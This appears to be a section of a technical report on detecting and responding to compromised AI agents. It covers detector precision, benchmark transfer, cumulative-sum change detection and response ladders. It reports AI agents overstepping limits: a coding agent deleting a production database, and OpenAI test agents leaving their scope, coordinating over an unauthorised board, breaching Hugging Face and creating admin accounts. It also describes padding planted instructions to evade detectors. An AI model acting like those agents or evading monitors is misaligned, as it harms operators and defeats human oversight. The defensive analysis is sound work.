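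Precision can therefore fall to a third of its value even when the detector, the attacker and the number of attacks stay the same. For the invoice agent, this could happen at the end of a quarter, when more suppliers change their bank details and staff work through a backlog. An operator who measured precision in a quiet week would overestimate it for busier periods.

Failed attacks, in which the agent reads a planted instruction but doesn't carry it out, are harder to classify. The logistic regression flagged 21.8% of them. These alerts are false by the definition used here, because the agent is not compromised, but the operator would probably want to know that someone is sending malicious invoices. Abbasi and colleagues scored these traces separately, and an operator could also report them separately.

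An extreme kind of hard negative behaves exactly like the program the detector is meant to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls such a program a behavioural twin. The paper is about finding AI agents that employees had installed on Windows computers without permission, which is a different problem from finding compromised agents. An unauthorised agent might keep a connection open to a language-model service and run commands on the computer. Its twin is the same script connected to an ordinary service, such as a catalogue of software packages.

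Canale and Soulis describe each program by its behaviour and its identity. Behaviour includes the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity means the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Twins are an agent and a harmless program with the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both the same verdict, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the harmless program.

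Two simple behavioural rules were tested on 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which were twins of agents. Both rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 69% for one rule and 71% for the other, but agents made up more than half of the test cases. The rule with 69% precision flagged 9 of the 12 agents and 4 of the 9 harmless workloads. If only one program in 100 were an agent, the same rates would give a precision of 1.7%.

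Canale and Soulis's own detector also identified the remote service and flagged none of the harmless workloads. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, because they had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same test, and everything ran on one computer. They also acknowledge that a richer behavioural detector might separate some agents from ordinary automation by the timing of their traffic, though the argument about exact twins would still hold.

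An uncompromised agent can behave just like a compromised one. For example, when an invoice agent receives new bank details, it pays into an account that isn't in its baseline, whether the details came from a supplier or a fraudster. Only outside information can show which payment is fraudulent.

### False alarms about new tools

A detector can also raise many false alarms when an agent starts using tools that were absent from the training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of a growing share of tools in the AgentDrift test traces. Hiding all the names raised the proportion of healthy sessions flagged from 4.5% to 73.7% for the neural network that read call sequences, and from 19.2% to 65.7% for the logistic regression.

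The detectors' ranking also changed. With every tool known, the full logistic regression and the neural network both had a higher AUROC than a simpler logistic regression that used only the ten behavioural features and not the tool names. Once about half of the calls went to unknown tools, the full logistic regression no longer did better than the simpler version. With all names hidden, the simpler version was clearly the best of the three, with an AUROC of 83.0% compared with 67.4% for the neural network.

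The cause was an input absent from the detectors' training data. When the logistic regression recognises none of a session's tools, all its tool counts are zero. In the tests on entirely new domains, this alone multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven, whether or not the session was healthy. One remedy is to hide some tool names at random during training, so that the detector learns to work without them. The neural network trained this way flagged only 5% to 7% of healthy sessions, however many names were hidden, but its AUROC still fell from 94.3% to 79.4%.

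This remedy doesn't solve every problem with thresholds. Another detector used an existing language model to convert the text of each step, including the tool's name, into numbers, so it could process new tool names. On ordinary test data it flagged 0.1% of healthy sessions. When the researchers left one domain out of training and tested on it, the false alarm rate rose to 4.6% for medical work, 4.9% for coding and 10.6% for web tasks. In the other two domains the threshold was too lenient, and recall fell to 34.5% for banking and 62.0% for email.

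An operator can reset the threshold on recent unlabelled sessions to return the number of alerts to its old level, but this doesn't improve how the detector ranks sessions. In the experiment, resetting the threshold reduced the logistic regression's false alarms but left its average false-positive rate between 22% and 31%. The neural network's recall dropped to between 12% and 27%.

### High scores that do not carry over

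The way researchers split their data can also make a detector look better than it is. Zavrak compared two splits on his own detector, which Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield. A random split puts some sessions of a task in the training data and others in the test data. A task-disjoint split keeps all sessions of a task in the same set.

The detector's AUROC fell from 89.8% on random splits to 64.0% on task-disjoint splits when its features were tool names, response lengths and a code for the arguments. Zavrak concludes that the detector had memorised which tools belonged to which task. When the features were the text of arguments and responses, the AUROC fell less, from 99.2% to 89.1%.

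Abbasi and colleagues found no such loss when they tested on unseen AgentDrift tasks. All tasks within an AgentDrift domain use the same set of tools, so a new task rarely involves anything unfamiliar. How much a random split inflates the score therefore depends on the benchmark, so an operator can't correct a published figure by subtracting a fixed amount.

Changing the benchmark reduced the detectors' performance far more. The researchers trained them on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where the AUROC ranged from 47% to 52%, no better than chance. At its original threshold, the logistic regression flagged 22.4% of benign traces and 22.5% of compromised ones.

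The same kinds of detector reached an AUROC between 74% and 99.6% when the researchers trained them on part of AgentDojo and tested them on other tasks from it, so AgentDojo itself was not too difficult. But the two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks, the models that produced the traces and the definition of a successful attack, and the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure.

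### A monitor trained on neither benchmark

AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor in which a language model compares each action with the user's request, did much better on the new data. Abbasi and colleagues tested its published prompt on AgentDojo and found an AUROC of 93.0% with Llama 3.3 70B and 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Neither version had been trained on the benchmark, although Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it using the results.

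These two AUROCs are nearly identical, but the corresponding precision values are very different. AlignmentCheck's own rule raises an alert for a session if the model flags any step. The table shows the results of this rule, with precision calculated for a prevalence of 2%.

| Benchmark and language model | Compromised sessions flagged | Healthy sessions flagged | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
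| AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift, Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Claude was much more precise than Llama on AgentDojo but slightly less precise on AgentDrift. The figure of 32.0% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%, because there were only 392 benign traces. Llama may have had an advantage on AgentDrift, since a model from the same family wrote those traces. An operator who chose a language model based on a single benchmark could easily pick the wrong one.

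At the lower prevalence, even Claude's better result would produce about 9 true alerts and 380 false ones across the fleet's 10,000 sessions, a precision of 2.3%. When attacks are rare, most alerts can be false even from a monitor that needs no baseline.

Several features of the study limit how far its figures apply elsewhere. AgentDrift is synthetic, and both benchmarks contain unrealistic clues. The detectors scored complete sessions after they had ended, so recall counts attacks found afterwards, not payments stopped. The researchers tested their own simple detectors, a reconstruction of one published design and one monitor prompt, so the results don't show how the other audited detectors would perform.

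The attackers in the tests also made no attempt to avoid detection, and a separate experiment suggests that detectors could miss far more attacks if they did. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the text containing each planted instruction, the logistic regression's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% and the neural network's fell from 68.2% to zero. Both had learned that attacked traces in AgentDrift tend to contain short tool results. The researchers didn't test whether agents would still obey the longer text.

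Precision in a real fleet could therefore be higher or lower than these figures. An operator can get a better estimate by running the detector on the fleet's recent sessions. If nearly all of those sessions are healthy, the share flagged is close to the detector's false-positive rate on that fleet's work, and a few hundred sessions are enough to show whether that rate is nearer 1% or 20%.

### What analysts do with mostly false alarms

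The people who sort security alerts usually work in a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's computers. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 of these practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion-detection systems overwhelming, and four did not.

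Alahmadi and colleagues describe how the tedious work of checking alarms can burn analysts out and eventually desensitise them, so that they stop reacting properly. They cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool had detected the malware, and the company's team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched this function off. The researchers say many security operations centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools.

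An earlier study by Kokulu and others concluded, by contrast, that practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how analysts use the term. Many alarms that outsiders would call false are what analysts call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. For example, it may report an outdated version of Java that the company knowingly keeps for an old system.

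*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one security operations centre (SOC) had collected over four years, or roughly 79,000 a day. Most of the alarms came from benign triggers, according to a summary of the study in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). A typical benign trigger is a vulnerability scan that the organisation scheduled itself.

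Benign triggers are often easier to deal with than false alarms with no apparent cause, which take longer to check. If the invoice agent raises an alert at the end of every month because of the backlog, the operator can attach the accounting calendar to the alert, and an analyst will understand it at once. But an attacker can exploit a familiar explanation. Axelsson mentions old advice that burglars should defeat an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Someone who wants to divert an invoice might likewise wait for the end of the month.

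Moosmann and colleagues tested how well twelve full-time analysts at a European centre judge real alarms. The analysts decided whether each of six cases from their own systems was a real security problem and explained why. They made the right decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly.

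If analysts correctly judged 83% of both the real and the false alerts among the fleet's 108 each day, they would recognise six or seven of the 8 real ones and dismiss the rest. They would also mistake about 17 of the 100 false alerts for attacks, so most of the cases they passed on would still be false (a precision of 28%). The wrong explanations could do further harm, because an analyst who closes a false alert for the wrong reason may later close a real one for the same reason.

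None of this work directly measures how analysts' accuracy changes as the share of false alarms grows. Alahmadi and colleagues report what practitioners said, and Moosmann and colleagues studied one centre without varying that share. Axelsson relied on research into power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. If that also holds for security analysts, a precision of 7% is far too low to keep their attention.

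### When a low-precision alert is still worth checking

Alerts with a precision of 7% can still be worth checking if each check is cheap. Suppose a check takes five minutes and costs $5, and finding a compromised session in time saves $5,000 on average. Checking all 108 alerts costs about $540 a day and saves $40,000. Checking saves money overall if precision is higher than the cost of a check divided by the average loss prevented by finding a compromised session, which here is 5/5,000, or 0.1%.

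The limit happens to equal the prevalence in the fleet, so checking every session would only break even, costing $50,000 a day and saving the same amount. Checking only the sessions that trigger alerts finds 8 of the 10 compromised sessions for about a hundredth of that cost, because an alert raises the chance that a session is compromised from 0.1% to 7.4%. The detector is therefore useful for deciding which sessions to check, even though most of its alerts are false.

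Canale and Soulis estimate that a false positive takes an analyst only a few minutes, but point out that it does more harm when the alert interrupts a user who has done nothing wrong. Similarly, reading an agent's trace doesn't disturb its work, but stopping a payment may leave a supplier unpaid.

The calculation also assumes that a five-minute check gives a clear answer. At that speed, checking 108 alerts takes nine hours, more than a full working day for one person. If each check requires a phone call and takes 20 minutes, the same alerts take 36 hours, and the company needs at least four more people. Software can do some checks without an analyst. For example, it can compare an account number with the supplier register in less than a second, so a person needs to examine only the payments with no match.

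A check after the session has ended may find the fraud too late to recover the money, in which case it prevents only later thefts. The assumption that analysts examine the hundredth alert as carefully as the first is also doubtful after a day when more than nine in ten were false. The operator can test this assumption by adding a few staged compromises to the queue and recording how many the analysts recognise.

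## What an earlier warning costs in false alarms

An operator who wants to stop a theft in time can get alerts sooner by lowering the threshold, but more of the agent's healthy behaviour will then set off false alarms. Results from change detection, a branch of statistics, show roughly how many extra false alarms come with an earlier warning.

### Adding up evidence action by action

Many attacks consist of actions that each look only slightly suspicious. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which Page published in 1954, combines the evidence from them. For each action x, the software adds the log-likelihood ratio used earlier, ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), to a running sum, where p₁ describes an attacker's actions and p₀ a healthy agent's. It resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative and raises an alert when the sum reaches a threshold h.

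Suppose a healthy invoice agent sends an email in one of every five actions, and a compromised agent does so in two of every three. Each email then adds ln((2/3)/(1/5)), or 1.2, to the sum, and every other action subtracts 0.9. Two emails followed by a database query take the sum from zero to 1.2, then 2.4, then 1.5. A healthy agent's average action subtracts 0.46, so its sum keeps returning to zero. A compromised agent's average action adds 0.51. D denotes this average evidence per action.

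The reset prevents a long healthy record from hiding an attack. An agent that makes five calls for each of 40 invoices a day performs 6,000 actions a month. Without the reset, its sum would be about −2,760 after a healthy month, and an attacker could carry out about 5,400 actions before the sum returned to zero.

### How much delay buys how few false alarms

If the agent is healthy, the chance that a sum starting from zero reaches h before it falls back is at most e⁻ʰ. A false alarm therefore takes at least eʰ fresh starts on average, and at least eʰ actions, because each start lasts at least one action. During an attack the sum grows by about D per action, so the detection delay is about h/D.

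If D is 0.5 and the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 actions, h is 9.2 and the delay is about 18 actions. If the operator accepts only one per million, h rises to 13.8 and the delay to about 28 actions. The table applies the same calculation to the fleet of 250 agents, which makes 50,000 tool calls a day.

| Mean actions between false alarms, at least | Threshold h | Average delay in actions | False alarms a day in the fleet, at most |
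|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 18 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 28 | 0.05 |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms delays detection by fewer than five actions. Halving the delay from 18 actions to 9 raises the limit on false alarms from 5 a day to 500. If an invoice agent works around the clock, 18 actions take a little over two hours, during which it handles three or four invoices. A delay of 28 actions lasts about three hours and 20 minutes, during which it handles five or six.

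The test can also use daily counts instead of single actions. Suppose an attack adds five messages a day to the invoice agent's usual 40, a shift of one standard deviation. The earlier threshold of three standard deviations has a 2.3% chance of catching the attack on any given day, so the first alert comes after 44 days on average. This shift gives a D of 0.5 per day. A cumulative sum with one false alarm per 370 days, the same rate as the simple threshold, would detect the attack in about 12 days.

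### What the approximations assume

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that no other test does much better than the cumulative sum when false alarms have to be very rare. According to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), his proof applies to observations that are independent and follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. Lorden compared tests whose mean time to a false alarm met a set minimum. He judged each by its delay in detecting a change that comes at the worst moment, after the earlier observations that help detection least.

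*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes how he treated the cumulative sum test as a collection of simpler tests. In effect, a new test starts at every action and checks whether the attacker has been in control since then. The cumulative sum raises an alert as soon as any of these tests does.

The cumulative sum is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure of delay, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls pessimistic. In practice, the sum may already be above zero when an attack begins, which shortens the delay slightly.

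An agent's actions are not independent. For example, a supplier lookup usually follows an incoming email. The software can allow for this by calculating the probability of each action given the ones before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that researchers have found tests for dependent observations whose detection delay approaches the theoretical minimum as false alarms become rare. The operator still has to estimate all those probabilities from a few weeks of traces.

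An error in p₁, which the operator has to guess, can let an attack go undetected. If the operator expects extra emails but the attacker only changes account numbers, the average action still subtracts 0.46 and the attack may never raise a real alert. An error in p₀ mainly causes false alarms. If a software update makes a healthy agent send confirmations, so that half its actions are emails, its average action adds 0.16. With h at 9.2, this causes a false alarm about every 56 actions.

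### How contamination lengthens the delay

With a contaminated baseline, the mixture described earlier replaces p₀, and D shrinks. The table continues the email example, with h still at 9.2, on the assumption that the operator has guessed the attacker's behaviour correctly.

| Share of baseline actions that are the attacker's | Emails as a share of baseline actions | Average evidence D | Average delay in actions |
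|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.51 | 18 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.39 | 24 |
| 50% | 43% | 0.11 | 84 |
| 90% | 62% | 0.005 | about 2,000 |
| 100% | 67% | 0 | no alert |

With 10% contamination, detection takes only six more actions, so this kind of test still works well when the baseline window includes a brief attack. At 50% the delay is about ten hours, and at 90% it is about ten days. At 100% the sum never changes, because every action adds exactly zero.

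A more blatant attack would shorten these delays, but not much below h/ln(1/ε), because the evidence from one action cannot exceed ln(1/ε), as shown earlier. At 90% contamination, that limit is about 87 actions.

### When the damage comes before the alert

A delay of 18 actions is acceptable if the attacker needs a week to copy the supplier database, but it is too long if the third action sends the money. To raise an alert before then, the sum has to reach h within two actions.

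In the example, the highest possible sum after two actions is 2.4, which requires two emails in a row. If the operator sets h to 2.4, a healthy agent triggers a false alarm about every 30 actions, assuming its actions are independent. The fleet would produce around 1,700 false alarms a day. Even then, the alert would come in time for only 44% of attacks, because only two in three of a compromised agent's actions are emails.

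A more informative feature, such as a payment to an unknown account, could provide enough evidence in a single action. But the payment itself does the damage, so the software has to examine it before it goes through and either block it or ask somebody to approve it. If one invoice in 100 names a new account, the fleet needs about 100 approvals a day. That is roughly as much work as checking the session detector's false alerts, but the check happens before the money leaves the company's account.

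An accident on 24 April 2026 shows how little time there can be. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental firms. The agent had been given a routine task in a test environment.

The figure of nine seconds comes from a post on X about the deletion by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* summarises. A single call to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, deleted the database and its backups, and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later said it had recovered the data and patched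 the outdated interface involved.

No attacker was involved, so the agent was not compromised in the sense used here, but a compromised agent with the same access could have made the same call. A cumulative sum does not help against a single call, and a person alerted at the moment of deletion could hardly have read the alert in nine seconds. Either a human approval requirement or a credential that did not permit deletion would have stopped the call, even if nobody knew how the agent usually behaved.

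Michael Vallas, a technologist at the security firm Goldilock Secure, draws a different conclusion from the case. He wants software alerts to trigger an immediate physical disconnection of critical systems, because an agent may already have reached the backups by the time staff have reviewed, validated and escalated an alert. This would shorten the response, but a disconnection triggered by the deletion call itself would probably have come too late for PocketOS. Automatic disconnection would also shut off systems in response to false alerts, which make up most alerts in the invoice fleet. Vallas acknowledges that every business has systems it never wants to turn off.

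### Scoring before, during or after the work

A detector can examine an action before it takes effect, while the session continues, or after the session ends. The later it checks, the more evidence it has. Suppose one session in 1,000 is compromised and D is 0.5 per call. After two calls by an attacker, the average evidence raises the probability of a compromise from 0.1% to about 0.3%. After a full five-call session, the probability is about 1.2%. It takes 14 calls, or nearly three sessions, to reach 50%.

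Scoring after the session therefore suits an investigation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used it after an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how language models worked through a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. By then, the attackers had taken credentials and data.

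Scoring during the session can limit further damage but cannot undo the action that raised the alert. It works best against attacks with many steps, where the summed score can rise while the early steps do little harm.

Reviewing each action before it runs is the only way to prevent a single harmful call, but it interrupts legitimate work whenever the reviewer flags a safe one. OpenAI offers such review in Codex, its coding agent. A second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI ran the reviewer on recorded sessions of the agents responsible. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

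This is a promising result from the company that makes the product, but it covers only sessions already known to be harmful. The burden of the review depends on how many harmless calls it also flags. Restricting it to calls with elevated permissions keeps that number down, but the review then misses any harmful call without them. For example, a payment to a fraudster may need no more permission than any other payment.

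### Waiting for a second alert

An operator who receives an alert can wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study in the *INFORMS Journal on Computing*, analyses this choice for computer systems where hackers are a very small share of the users. It proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait after an alert before acting, so that operators act on fewer false alerts without ignoring real ones.

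The researchers treat the problem as a stochastic dynamic program, a method for choosing a series of decisions when each outcome depends partly on chance. They use it to derive the best overall waiting time. Because the best policy is often hard to apply, they also derive a myopic policy, which looks only a step ahead. In their simulations, it behaved much like the best policy. It also did better than common rules such as m-strike policies, which act after a fixed number of signals.

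In the invoice fleet, waiting can be worthwhile if the attackers stay in control of the same agents. The session detector's 108 daily alerts included 8 real ones. Suppose the operator waits for each flagged agent's next session. With 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags about 6.4 of the 8 compromised agents again and one of the 100 healthy ones, which raises precision from 7% to 86%.

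Suppose suspending a healthy agent costs $500. Acting on every first alert then costs about $50,000 a day. If the operator waits for a second alert, the 8 attackers get one more session each, and the 1.6 who raise no second alert might get another five each before something else exposes them. Waiting would then lead to 16 extra compromised sessions and one wrongly suspended agent.

If an attacker steals $1,000 per session, waiting costs $16,500 and is clearly better than acting at once. At $5,000 per session, waiting costs $80,500 and acting at once is better. The two policies cost the same at about $3,100 per session. This comparison applies only to alerts that a quick check can't settle, since a $5 check with a clear answer is cheaper than either policy.

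The gain in precision depends on the second alert being independent of the first. Many false alarms have a lasting cause. If a supplier has changed banks, its next invoice will raise an alert for the same reason, and the second alert adds almost no evidence. The operator should give more weight to a second alert that comes from a different feature, such as an unusual recipient after an unusual account number.

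Waiting for a second alert also works only if the attacker stays. A thief who needs only one session will be gone by then, and the theft will have succeeded. Waiting therefore makes sense for slow leaks but not for payments or deletions.

### How long detection and containment took in 2026

Unusually exact times are available for the intrusion at Hugging Face. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which the company was testing for their ability to exploit security flaws, and no outsider had hijacked them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. They exceeded their scope while trying to pass the test. The case is therefore of little help in recognising a hijacked agent, but it shows how quickly agents can act and how slowly organisations may respond.

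Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their numbers are estimates because they relied on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts.

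The table shows three episodes in UTC, based on the reports by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Episode | Start | What noticed it, and when | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over a software package service inside OpenAI | 26 June, 20:15 | OpenAI's security monitoring tool, 27 June | OpenAI takes the service offline on 5 July |
| Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's live systems | 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's anomaly detection, by 13 July | Last recorded action on 13 July, 14:14 |
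| Agents gain further control of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs at 17:37 |

In June, detection took about a day and containment about eight more. Staff traced the alert of 27 June to the security test, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents continued until their activity made the package service unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A more sensitive detector would not have changed the decision of 27 June, because staff already had the alert.

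Hugging Face used anomaly detection in which a language model sorted security signals, and the combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. About 58 hours passed between the first loss of data and the last recorded action. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, gives one reason for the delay. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the signals' severity ratings stayed too low and nobody combined them in time. The agents moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

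Compared with these response times, the statistical delay is short. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 July, 02:28, and 13 July, 14:14, including preparations outside Hugging Face's systems. That is an average of 2.7 actions a minute, and noze's daily figures give 5.3 a minute on 11 July, the busiest day. If a detector had processed all the actions as one stream with a D of 0.5, the 28 actions needed for one false alarm per million would have taken about ten minutes at the average pace. Raising the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would have saved about three minutes.

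OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. The discovery began with the 19 July alert, which was about different activity, inside OpenAI's own systems. In the five and a half hours between that alert and when the first runs were stopped, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

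These agents might also have been hard to catch with a learned baseline. They had been leaving each other messages in the package service since May, so a baseline recorded in June would have included such messages as normal traffic. The attack on Hugging Face would still have been new.

OpenAI has since extended a monitor that reads its models' reasoning as well as their actions. The company says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, since the agents had reached the internet three days before they obtained any data from Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what had happened, and the assessment doesn't show how many false alerts the team would have received in the same weeks.

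The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together the two limits allow about an hour before a pause, or about 320 actions at the pace of 11 July.

Under this rule, an unresolved alert leads to a pause. That is acceptable in an internal test, where a pause disrupts little, but it would disrupt more in the invoice fleet. If analysts failed to clear 20 of the 100 daily false alerts within half an hour, up to 20 healthy agents a day would stop paying suppliers.

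## What an anomaly alert should set in motion

An operator who pauses a healthy agent loses some work, but may lose much more by leaving a compromised one running. The operator can compare these losses in advance to work out how likely a compromise must be to justify a given response.

### When a response is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an agent is compromised. Let C be the cost of a response if the agent turns out to be healthy, and L the loss the response prevents if the agent is compromised. Acting wastes (1 − p)C on average, and doing nothing costs pL. Acting is therefore cheaper if

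p > C/(C + L).

Suppose a successful attack through one agent would cost the company $100,000. An inquiry that costs $10 is then worthwhile if p exceeds 10/100,010, or about 0.01%. The table also gives the thresholds for two stronger responses and repeats the calculation for a $5,000 loss, the average assumed earlier for a compromised invoice session.

| Response | Cost if the agent is healthy | Threshold if the loss is $100,000 | Threshold if the loss is $5,000 |
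|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | $10 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Suspended credentials | $500 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Full stop | $20,000 | 17% | 80% |

An average alert from the invoice fleet's session detector has a 7.4% chance of being real. That is enough to justify suspending the agent's credentials, but not a full stop, when $100,000 is at stake, and only an inquiry when $5,000 is at stake. The detector's score therefore needs a separate threshold for each response, and these thresholds depend on how much damage the agent can do.

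These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing. If a milder response is available, L should include only the extra loss that the stronger one prevents. Suppose suspending credentials already prevents $95,000 of the $100,000 loss. A full stop then costs an extra $19,500 if the alarm is false and saves an extra $5,000 if it is real, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 80%.

The rule also deals in averages. A company that a single large theft would bankrupt should act at lower probabilities than these.

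### From a score to a probability

To convert an anomaly score into a probability of compromise, the operator needs the prevalence of compromise and a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a compromised session is to raise such an alert than a healthy one. The session detector flags 80% of compromised sessions and 1% of healthy ones, so its alerts have a ratio of 80. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, that gives the 7.4% above. At the same prevalence, an alert needs a ratio of about 5 to reach the 0.5% threshold for suspending credentials and about 200 to reach the 17% threshold for a full stop.

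As shown earlier, a contaminated baseline caps this ratio and so limits which responses a score can justify. With $100,000 at stake and 10% contamination, a single action could justify suspending the agent's credentials but not stopping it entirely, however high the action's score. At 50% contamination, it could justify only an inquiry.

### A ladder of responses

Several milder responses are available before a full stop. The table shows a possible ladder for the invoice fleet, with the mildest response first.

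| Response | What leads to it | Who decides | How fast | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed logging | A slightly raised score | Software | At once | Return to normal logging |
| Second automated check | A score above the first threshold | Software | Within seconds or minutes | Nothing to undo |
| Approval for risky actions | An alert that the second check can't explain | Software imposes the rule, an employee approves each action | Before the next risky action | Lift the requirement |
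| Read-only access | Several unexplained alerts, or an unauthorised change | Software or on-call staff | Within a minute | Restore write access and release the waiting work |
| Suspended credentials | A probability above the agent's threshold | Software, under a rule written in advance, or on-call staff | Within minutes | Two people restore access after a review |
| Human decision | A case file with the trace, the alerts and the possible damage | An analyst with authority over the agent | Within half an hour in urgent cases | Reopen the case |

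More detailed logging adds evidence without disturbing the agent. For an invoice agent, this could mean saving the full text of every email and a daily copy of the agent's memory. The agent should not be able to alter these records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends using the logs of the systems that receive the agent's calls and treating what the agent reports about its own actions as an unverified claim.

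The second check should bring in new information, for example by comparing an account number with the supplier register or the agent's action with the user's request.

An approval requirement affects only actions that could do serious damage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* describes an agent that finds a subscription renewal while processing an approved invoice. The agent may infer that the renewal is part of its task and try to pay for it. OpenAI recommends an approval step outside the agent, so that routine invoices proceed but a person must approve any new commitment.

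Approvals can reduce the number of tasks agents complete if they apply all the time. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) re-creates security incidents with language-model agents and tests defences against them. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, agents running on GPT-5.6-luna completed their task in 7 of 27 sessions (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small language model selected which tool calls to hold back. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the model held back 78% of calls. On a set of office tasks where no attack succeeded even without this defence, it cut the agents' task success rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. An operator who requires approvals only after an alert avoids most of this disruption.

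An approval should also apply to only one exact version of a tool. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* includes a test in which a tool changes after the user approves it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval referred to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when software compared a fingerprint of the tool's description with the approved version at every call.

Read-only access stops more attacks, but it also stops most of an agent's useful work. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a guard that checks tool calls against formal rules, reports that a read-only setting reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. An invoice agent could remain more useful if it kept drafting payments and ledger entries for an employee to release later. Even a strict guard on tool calls can't stop harm done through the agent's answers. In customer service and travel,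 attacks of this kind succeeded in 30.2% of guarded episodes and 41.0% of unguarded ones.

Narrower restrictions can disrupt very little legitimate work. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tests a system that watches coding agents' requests to the operating system and denies individual requests that look harmful and unrelated to the task. About 3.4% of benign tool calls had at least one request wrongly denied, but only 0.25% failed as a result, because most tools could work without the denied request. When C is this low, even a weak alert can justify the restriction.

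Suspended credentials also stop an attacker who has stolen them and calls the tools directly. Ending the agent's process would not affect that attacker.

In the last step, a person takes over the case and can return to any milder response or stop the agent. In a simple version from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, a reviewer opens a flagged agent's timeline and either quarantines the agent or clears the flags.

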